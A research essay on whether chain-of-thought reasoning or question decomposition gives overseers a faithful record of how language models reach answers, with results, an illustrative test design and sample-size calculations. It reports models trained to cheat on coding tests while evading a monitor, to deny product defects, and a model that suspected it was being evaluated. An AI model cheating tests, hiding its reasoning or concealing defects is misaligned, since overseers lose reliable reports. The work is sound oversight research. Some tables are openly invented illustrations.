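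Distillation goes further and removes the visible steps. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite work by Christiano and colleagues (2018) and Snell and colleagues (2022), who answered questions by decomposition and then trained the original model to produce the improved answers directly. For the Shins question, the training example would be the question followed by "yes", without the two dates. The trained model needs one call instead of several and, if the training works, answers about as well as decomposition did.

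An overseer could still inspect the subanswers that produced the training data, but there would be none to inspect when the model later answers a new question. Distillation would thus deliberately fulfill the second forecast by moving the benefit of decomposition into the direct answer. If developers then used the new model to answer the subquestions of harder problems, each subanswer could hide work that earlier models had written out.

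### Training the ordinary chain of thought instead

Training could also make an ordinary chain of thought more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, from October 2026, Anwar and colleagues gave a model several attempts at each question and rewarded reasoning that helped predict the output that followed it. For each output, the reward is:

(1/length) × [ln P(output | question, its own reasoning) − ln(average P(output | question, reasoning from each attempt))]

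Suppose there are four attempts, and an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the term in brackets is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after the reasoning from all four attempts, the term is zero, because the reasoning adds no information about the output beyond what is in the question.

Anwar and colleagues concentrated the training on the less informative chains of thought. They also penalized the model for changing which outputs followed a given piece of reasoning, to make it harder for the model to invent a private code. The reward didn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it didn't teach the model how to evade a particular monitor.

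They tried the method on models that other training had made harder to monitor, and on models without this problem. The table gives percentages from four of their tests.

| Model and setting | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, previously trained to cheat on coding tests and evade a monitor | Programs that cheat | 86.3 | 26.6 |
| | Cheating programs that the monitor catches | 1.4 | 37.4 |
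| GPT-OSS-120B, previously trained to conceal product defects | Cases where it denies a defect | 55.6 | 24.5 |
| | Denials that the monitor catches | 39.5 | 93.1 |
| A 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, harmful requests | Monitor's balanced accuracy in predicting a safe or unsafe reply | 63.8 | 74.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, graduate-level science questions | Chains of thought with a passage that clearly shifts the answer | 41.9 | 45.5 |

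In the coding test, false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain, since a model rewarded for writing more reached about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating. But the monitor missed most of the cheating that remained, and the customer-service model still denied defects far more often than before it was trained to conceal them, when the rate was 0.7%.

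The last row of the table comes closest to measuring how much the answer relies on the reasoning, and it is the weakest result. The 95% intervals, 35% to 49% before training and 38% to 53% after it, overlap almost completely, and more than half the chains of thought still had no passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. When Anwar and colleagues cut the reasoning short, they found that it had more influence on the outcome after training in the coding and customer-service settings, but not on the harmful requests. They have better evidence that training makes reasoning informative to a monitor than that it makes answers depend on the reasoning.

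If a model gives the same short answer on every attempt, whatever its reasoning says, the reward is close to zero, leaving training little to improve. This inference from the formula suggests that the method will have the least effect on questions the model can answer without written steps. Anwar and colleagues say further work is needed to show how well the gains last as models get better at answering without a chain of thought.

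The method compares well with decomposition in accuracy and convenience. In another experiment, earlier training had shortened the reasoning of a GPT-OSS-120B model. On the science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, as scored by another model, and kept 80% of the token savings. It preserved or improved accuracy on two other sets of questions. The trained model also needs only one call and receives the whole question, so it doesn't lose context, but it also receives any hint the question contains.

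Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on the same model, or combined them. A developer could reward a decomposing model when its subanswers help predict its final answer, which would counter the tendency to produce subanswers without relying on them. The developer would have to exclude the calls that answer subquestions from this reward. Otherwise, the model might learn to guess the original question during those calls and include its answer in the replies.

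## Running the tests on one model, and the scaling study that would settle the question

An overseer who has to choose now between an ordinary chain of thought and decomposition can't wait for a comparison across model generations. Testing one model on one task is much easier, and the result is more useful to that overseer than a general trend.

### Testing one model on one task

Suppose a company wants a model to decide what to do about customers' accounts. Its contracts allow four actions, which are doing nothing, sending a reminder, charging a fee or suspending the service. The company has audited many past cases, so it knows the right action for each one and the facts that lead to it, such as the balance and the number of days overdue. Before it sees any results, it writes down what would persuade it to use each method. Then it runs the tests:

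1. The model answers 300 cases directly, then with a chain of thought, then with factored decomposition. The company turns off any hidden reasoning for the direct answers.
2. The company replaces one step in each chain of thought, or one subanswer before recomposition, with a false value that calls for a different action. It leaves the model room to comment, and counts how often the model follows the false value, openly corrects it or silently gives its original answer. It also makes some edits that shouldn't matter, as a baseline.
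3. The company adds a note from a sales manager who favors a wrong action. It counts hidden influences, which are answers that switch to the manager's choice when nothing in the written record mentions the note.

The company counts hidden influences because disclosure rates can mislead even within one method. When Luo and colleagues told Qwen3.5 9B to ignore any opinion the user expressed, its disclosure rate fell from 22.5% to 1.9%, although its explanations became somewhat more faithful by another measure.

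The numbers in this table are invented. The easy task involves one invoice with one due date. The hard task involves a year of charges, refunds and part payments under terms that changed twice.

| Measure (%) | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, direct answer | 96 | 38 |
| Accuracy, CoT | 97 | 84 |
| Accuracy, factored decomposition | 95 | 80 |
| After a false step in CoT: followed / openly corrected / silently ignored | 22 / 18 / 60 | 86 / 8 / 6 |
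| After a false subanswer: followed / openly corrected / silently ignored | 30 / 12 / 58 | 88 / 7 / 5 |
| Accuracy with the manager's note, CoT | 95 | 66 |
| Accuracy with the manager's note, factored decomposition | 94 | 76 |
| Hidden influences, CoT | 2 | 14 |
| Hidden influences, factored decomposition | 1 | 4 |

On the easy task, the company should skip decomposition. The model silently ignores more than half the false values with either method, so neither record is a good guide to how it reached its answer. The manager's note rarely matters because the model can already do the task. The company could use the direct answers and check a sample against the invoices by looking up two dates for each. If it needs a record that determines the answer, it could have a program compare the dates.

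On the hard task, the model depends on its written work with both methods, so reliance gives the company no reason to prefer decomposition. The manager's note does. It lowers accuracy by 18 points with CoT but only 4 with factored decomposition, which also has far fewer hidden influences. If a fraction f of real cases come with a misleading note, the two methods are equally accurate when:

84 − 18f = 80 − 4f

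This gives f = 2/7, or about 29%. A company that sees misleading notes less often than that would get more right answers from CoT. But it may consider a hidden influence worse than an ordinary mistake. If it counts each hidden influence as two additional errors, factored decomposition becomes the better choice once 12% of cases have a misleading note.

The same calculation with the real 2023 averages gives a threshold of about 35%. In the 2023 experiment, decomposition also increased reliance, which it doesn't do in either invented task. The case for decomposition would be strongest on a task where the model used its subanswers but silently ignored its chain of thought.

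With 300 cases, the company can be confident about the large differences in the table but not the small ones. The 4-point drop in accuracy on the hard task has a standard error of about 3 points if the two scores are treated as independent, so the 29% threshold is very rough. Even if the company found no silent overrides in 300 edited cases, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

The company should also repeat the tests whenever the provider updates the model. Bentham and colleagues couldn't check the 2023 results on model size using Anthropic's own models, partly because they couldn't tell whether the public version was still one of those tested.

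### Which models and tasks to use

To find out how decomposition's value changes as models improve, researchers need two series of models.

The first series is a single model family at several sizes. Qwen3 is a good choice because its developers used the same amount of text, 36 trillion tokens, to train each of the sizes that Xin tested. The larger Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models were also trained on more text, so a difference between sizes could come from either the model's size or the amount of training text.

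The second series is several generations of one developer's leading models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. These results would matter more to most overseers but would be harder to explain, because generations differ in much more than size. For example, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase CoT controllability, which is how well a model can control its chain of thought's content. A developer might also train one generation to reason more informatively, as Anwar and colleagues did. Reliance could then rise or fall for reasons unrelated to ability.

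The tasks need known intermediate answers and a way to increase difficulty without changing anything else. Xin's box problems have both, but if a series of swaps is split into stretches, the last subanswer is also the final answer, and the model can copy it. Using two rows of boxes would avoid this. Each row has its own starting arrangement and swaps, and the question is how many positions hold the same letter in both rows at the end. There are two subquestions, each asking for one row's final arrangement.

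Suppose the rows end as A C D B and A D C B. They match in the first and last boxes, so the answer is 2. If researchers replace the second arrangement with A C D B, a model that uses the replacement will answer 4. The only possible answers are 0, 1, 2 and 4, since three matches force a fourth. If the researchers choose problems so that each answer is equally common, guessing will be right 25% of the time.

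Researchers should also test ordinary factual questions, because a result that holds only for boxes would be of little use. Madhwal and colleagues have published 1,433 questions with checked subquestions. One drawback is that hard factual questions are often hard because the model doesn't know a fact, and decomposition can't supply it. When the strongest models answered the plain question and the list of subquestions differently, both answers were wrong in 67% of the cases summarized. Putting invented facts in short documents would let researchers add steps without requiring the model to know more.

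The other drawback is that "known" intermediate answers can be less certain than they seem. In one printed example, the question is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The last subquestion asks for a city, although the original question asks for a country. The answer also depends on the meaning of "founding member". It is Germany among the six countries that founded the earlier European Communities, but Denmark among the twelve that signed the Maastricht Treaty. A model might be marked wrong only because it chose the other meaning.

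### The five methods

The study would compare five methods on the two-row problems:

| Method | What the model has when it gives the final answer |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | Both starting rows and both lists of swaps |
| CoT | The same, plus steps it wrote in any form |
| CoT decomposition | The same, plus subquestions and subanswers it wrote in the same context |
| Factored decomposition, question visible | The same, plus subquestions and subanswers from separate contexts |
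| Factored decomposition, question withheld | The two final arrangements and an instruction to count matching boxes |

The last two methods differ in whether the model can bypass the subanswers. When the question is withheld, the model has no swaps to work through, so if its answers still don't match an edited arrangement, it is probably having trouble counting matches. The rate at which it follows edits in this version is a ceiling for the rate when the question is visible. For example, if a model follows 97% of edits with the question withheld and 60% with it visible, bypassing probably explains most of the difference.

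The researchers would also have to treat the methods evenly, which the 2023 experiment did not do. Every method should use the same worked problems, the same kind of edit and the same instruction about deferring to written work, and should let the model say that something looks wrong. The researchers should also test direct answers with filler as long as the written steps, in case the extra text helps by itself. And they should run factored decomposition twice, once with subquestions they supply and once with subquestions the model writes, because a loss of accuracy that occurs only with the model's subquestions comes from bad decomposition.

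### The same problems and matched accuracy

The researchers should first give every model the same problems, since that is the comparison that matters to someone with a fixed task. They should then choose the number of swaps for each model so that the models are about equally accurate. One comparison would match the models' accuracy when answering directly, which shows how much each model needs its written steps. Another would match their accuracy with a chain of thought, since a model that makes more mistakes will follow fewer edits correctly.

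Xin's results already include two models of different sizes with nearly the same accuracy. The Qwen3 base models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters got 84.0% and 84.7% of the 24-swap problems right with written steps. Both followed the edit on 93.4% of problems where their own early steps had been correct, so size made no difference in this pair. One pair can't establish a rule, and there are no decomposition results for these two models. The larger study should test whether other models with similar accuracy also follow edits equally often, whatever their size.

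One participant in the 2023 discussion suggested using checkpoints from different points in training, but this is hard to do. Xin tried eight OLMo 2 checkpoints. The best got its early steps right only 20% of the time, and one had only 11 usable problems out of 1,800. Changing the number of swaps is a more practical way to match models.

The problems must also cover the point where direct answering begins to fail. Xin's largest Qwen3 models could often solve problems with two swaps directly but not four, and Xin didn't test three. Researchers would need to test more levels in that range, and probably much longer problems for the leading models.

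### What each position predicts

If the argument that decomposition grows more valuable is right, models should rely less on an ordinary chain of thought as they become more capable, but just as much on subanswers. If the argument that it grows less viable is right, they should rely less on subanswers too, or decomposition should reduce accuracy by more. If only difficulty relative to the model matters, reliance should rise and fall together for both methods. For factored decomposition, the reliance predictions apply to the version with the question visible.

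| Position | CoT reliance on the same problems | Factored reliance on the same problems | Accuracy cost | When models are matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More valuable | Falls | Holds | Stays flat or shrinks | Factored reliance stays higher where direct accuracy is high |
| Less viable | May fall | Falls, unless the cost rises | Rises, unless reliance falls | More capable models still use subanswers less or lose more accuracy |
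| Only relative difficulty matters | Changes with direct accuracy | Changes by about the same amount | No separate prediction | Model size makes no difference |

On the same problems, the last two positions can produce identical results. Suppose a small model follows 95% of edits with both methods on four-swap problems. A larger model, which can often solve these directly, follows 60% with CoT and 92% with factored decomposition. That would support the first position, provided the accuracy cost hadn't risen. If the larger model instead follows 60% and 58%, it is using its subanswers less, but the result doesn't reveal whether the cause is greater capability or easier problems. The researchers would then give it 12-swap problems that it finds as hard as the small model found four. A return to 95% with both methods would point to relative difficulty. If factored reliance stayed near 58%, that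 would support the view that decomposition becomes less viable with capability itself. (These figures are also invented.)

Each position could turn out to be wrong:

- If factored reliance falls about as much as CoT reliance, or the accuracy cost clearly grows, decomposition isn't becoming more valuable in the way its supporters expect. If CoT reliance never falls, even on problems the models can answer directly, there is no growing problem for decomposition to solve.
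- If factored reliance holds and the cost doesn't grow, even for the most capable models on problems they can answer directly, the claim of declining viability is wrong.
- If models with the same direct accuracy differ in reliance according to size, or if the two methods separate as direct accuracy rises, relative difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

The researchers need to define "holds", because a small study may miss a real decline. They could decide in advance that reliance holds if they can rule out a drop of more than 5 points. The answer will probably differ between tasks too. Separate contexts might stay useful for factual questions that come with misleading opinions but add nothing on the boxes task.

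### How many questions

For two methods tested on separate questions, the number needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%.

| Rates to tell apart | Questions per arm |
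|---|---|
| 80% and 75% | About 1,100 |
| 80% and 70% | About 290 |
| 90% and 80% | About 200 |
| 97% and 95% | About 1,500 |
| 86.0% and 81.8% (CoT and factored accuracy in 2023) | About 1,200 |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 1,200 questions in all, which was about enough to detect the average drop in accuracy they found. With only the 300 questions from a single task, they would have had about a 29% chance of detecting a drop of that size.

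Asking both methods the same questions reduces the number needed, because only questions where exactly one method is right provide evidence of a difference. If d is the share of such questions and δ is the difference in accuracy, the requirement becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

When Tran and Kiela compared a single model with a divided system, exactly one of the two systems was right on about 17% of questions. At that rate, detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy takes around 520 questions instead of 1,100.

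The predictions mostly concern how a difference changes between models, which is harder to measure than the difference itself. If the samples are independent and rates are near 80%, researchers need about 2,000 questions for each combination of model and method to detect that one method's reliance fell 5 points more than the other's. The edit test also can't use questions where the model's original answer didn't match its own steps. If that happens 20% of the time, researchers need nearly 1,400 questions to get 1,100 usable ones.

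Six model sizes, eight difficulty levels and 1,100 questions come to 52,800 runs for each condition. There are 14 conditions (five methods unedited, four with an edit and five with a misleading cue), so the total is about 740,000 runs. Xin produced 180,000 outputs on one 16 GB graphics card, so the open-model part is feasible, although each factored run takes several calls. A pilot could show which levels are worth testing on the leading models, where calls cost more.

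Even if there were no real differences, about one in 20 of the hundreds of possible comparisons would look significant by chance. The researchers should name a few main comparisons beforehand and treat the rest as exploratory.

The cue test can run short of cases for a different reason, which is that hints may change few answers. Luo and colleagues tested 2,000 questions, and a hint moved Gemma 4 12B to the hinted answer on 86 of them. The model's disclosure rate on those 86 was 12%, with an interval of 5% to 21%. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either way would take around 160 switched answers, or nearly 4,000 questions if hints switched answers at the same rate. Measuring how often a hint changes the answer without being disclosed, across all the questions, makes better use of the data.

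### Practical obstacles

Astra came close to saturating the tasks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, but researchers can make the boxes task harder by adding swaps until the model fails. They need to do this for the written methods as well as for direct answers, because scores of 99% and 99.5% reveal very little about how much accuracy is lost by using one method instead of another.

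New box problems also make memorized answers unlikely, because one row with 12 swaps has about 52 billion possible combinations of starting arrangement and swaps. Memorization is a bigger concern with factual questions, where a model might have seen the question and answer in training and could recall the answer without reasoning. Using invented facts helps reduce memorization too.

A model asked for a direct answer may still use hidden reasoning, as GPT-5.1 did in Madhwal and colleagues' tests. Researchers should turn reasoning off and check that the provider reports no reasoning tokens, and leave a model out of the direct comparison if they can't do both. They should do the same at recomposition, where a model could otherwise work through the original question without showing it. These steps wouldn't reveal extra computation inside a looped architecture, but direct accuracy would include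 that computation as part of what the model can do without writing.

Even with reasoning off, a small model told to answer at once may perform below its ability. In Boppana and colleagues' tests, forced answers improved relative to the internal probe as models grew, perhaps because the smaller models were worse at responding to an unusual prompt. If so, some of the apparent growth in no-CoT ability would be growth in the ability to follow instructions. Probes on the open models would help check this.

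A model may also recognize that someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A box puzzle is less likely to raise this suspicion than an alignment test, but an absurd subanswer might still make a model more careful than usual. To reduce this risk, the researchers could take false arrangements from a weaker model's real mistakes and mix them with many unedited problems. They could also compare results by whether the model mentions a test, though a direct answer leaves no text to search for such mentions.

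The hardest obstacle to overcome is that some providers don't show raw reasoning. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that monitors caught over 50 percentage points more of GPT-5's secret side tasks when they could see its reasoning, but the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much smaller. This may be because the researchers had only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, or because monitors already caught Sonnet very often without seeing any reasoning. A comparison of model generations would be ambiguous in the same way if one model's reasoning were available in full and another's only in summary.

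Outsiders also can't edit reasoning they never see. Even when a model writes its steps in an ordinary reply, some interfaces don't allow researchers to edit a partial reply and have the model continue from it. Bentham and colleagues gave this as another reason they couldn't repeat the 2023 procedure through Anthropic's interface.

For closed models, the factored decomposition half of the study is easier to run than the CoT half. Subanswers are ordinary outputs that the experimenter puts into the next prompt, so anyone who can call the model can edit them. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers could turn off the built-in reasoning and ask for written steps in the reply, but the results might not apply to the long hidden reasoning those models normally do.

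Randomness is a smaller problem. Madhwal and colleagues couldn't control it through the GPT-5.1 interface, but running each unedited problem twice would show how much it matters.

### What researchers already have

No published study appears to have run all five methods together, but several supply parts of it:

| Source | What it supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Xin | Graded problems, exact edits, direct and CoT results, with outputs and code | Decomposition, and models above 14 billion parameters |
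| Madhwal and colleagues | Questions, prompts and accuracy with subquestions in one call and in separate calls, for nine models | Edits, misleading cues, recomposition and a true direct answer from GPT-5.1 |
| Luo and colleagues | Factored decomposition on three recent open models | Edited subanswers, graded difficulty and a longer series of sizes |
| Guan and colleagues | Datasets, scoring code and a filter for noisy intervention tests | Decomposition |
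| *Monitoring Monitorability* | Comparisons of small and large models at equal ability | Decomposition |

Madhwal and colleagues' detailed results also show why the study needs graded difficulty within one task. Their question sets differ in subject and style as well as difficulty, so the results can't separate the effects of each. With separate calls, GPT-5.1 lost more on a harder set, dropping 7.8 points on MuSiQue, its hardest, but gaining 2.4 on Bamboogle, one of its easiest. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less on a harder set, dropping only 2.0 points on MuSiQue, also its hardest, but 6.8 on FRAMES, where its scores were much higher.

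Taylor and colleagues' pre-release tests already cover a series of frontier models that most outsiders can't access. Adding factored decomposition to those tests, with and without the question at the last stage, would supply much of the missing evidence on new generations of models. If developers also published perplexities and no-CoT time horizons, as draganover has urged, others could place those generations on a common scale.

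OpenAI could run the cleanest version of the study, because it has already trained a family of models that differ mainly in pretraining compute, and it can read and edit their raw reasoning. Outsiders could start with the open Qwen3 models, using Xin's code and the two-row problems, to find out whether the methods give different results at all before anyone pays for runs on frontier models.
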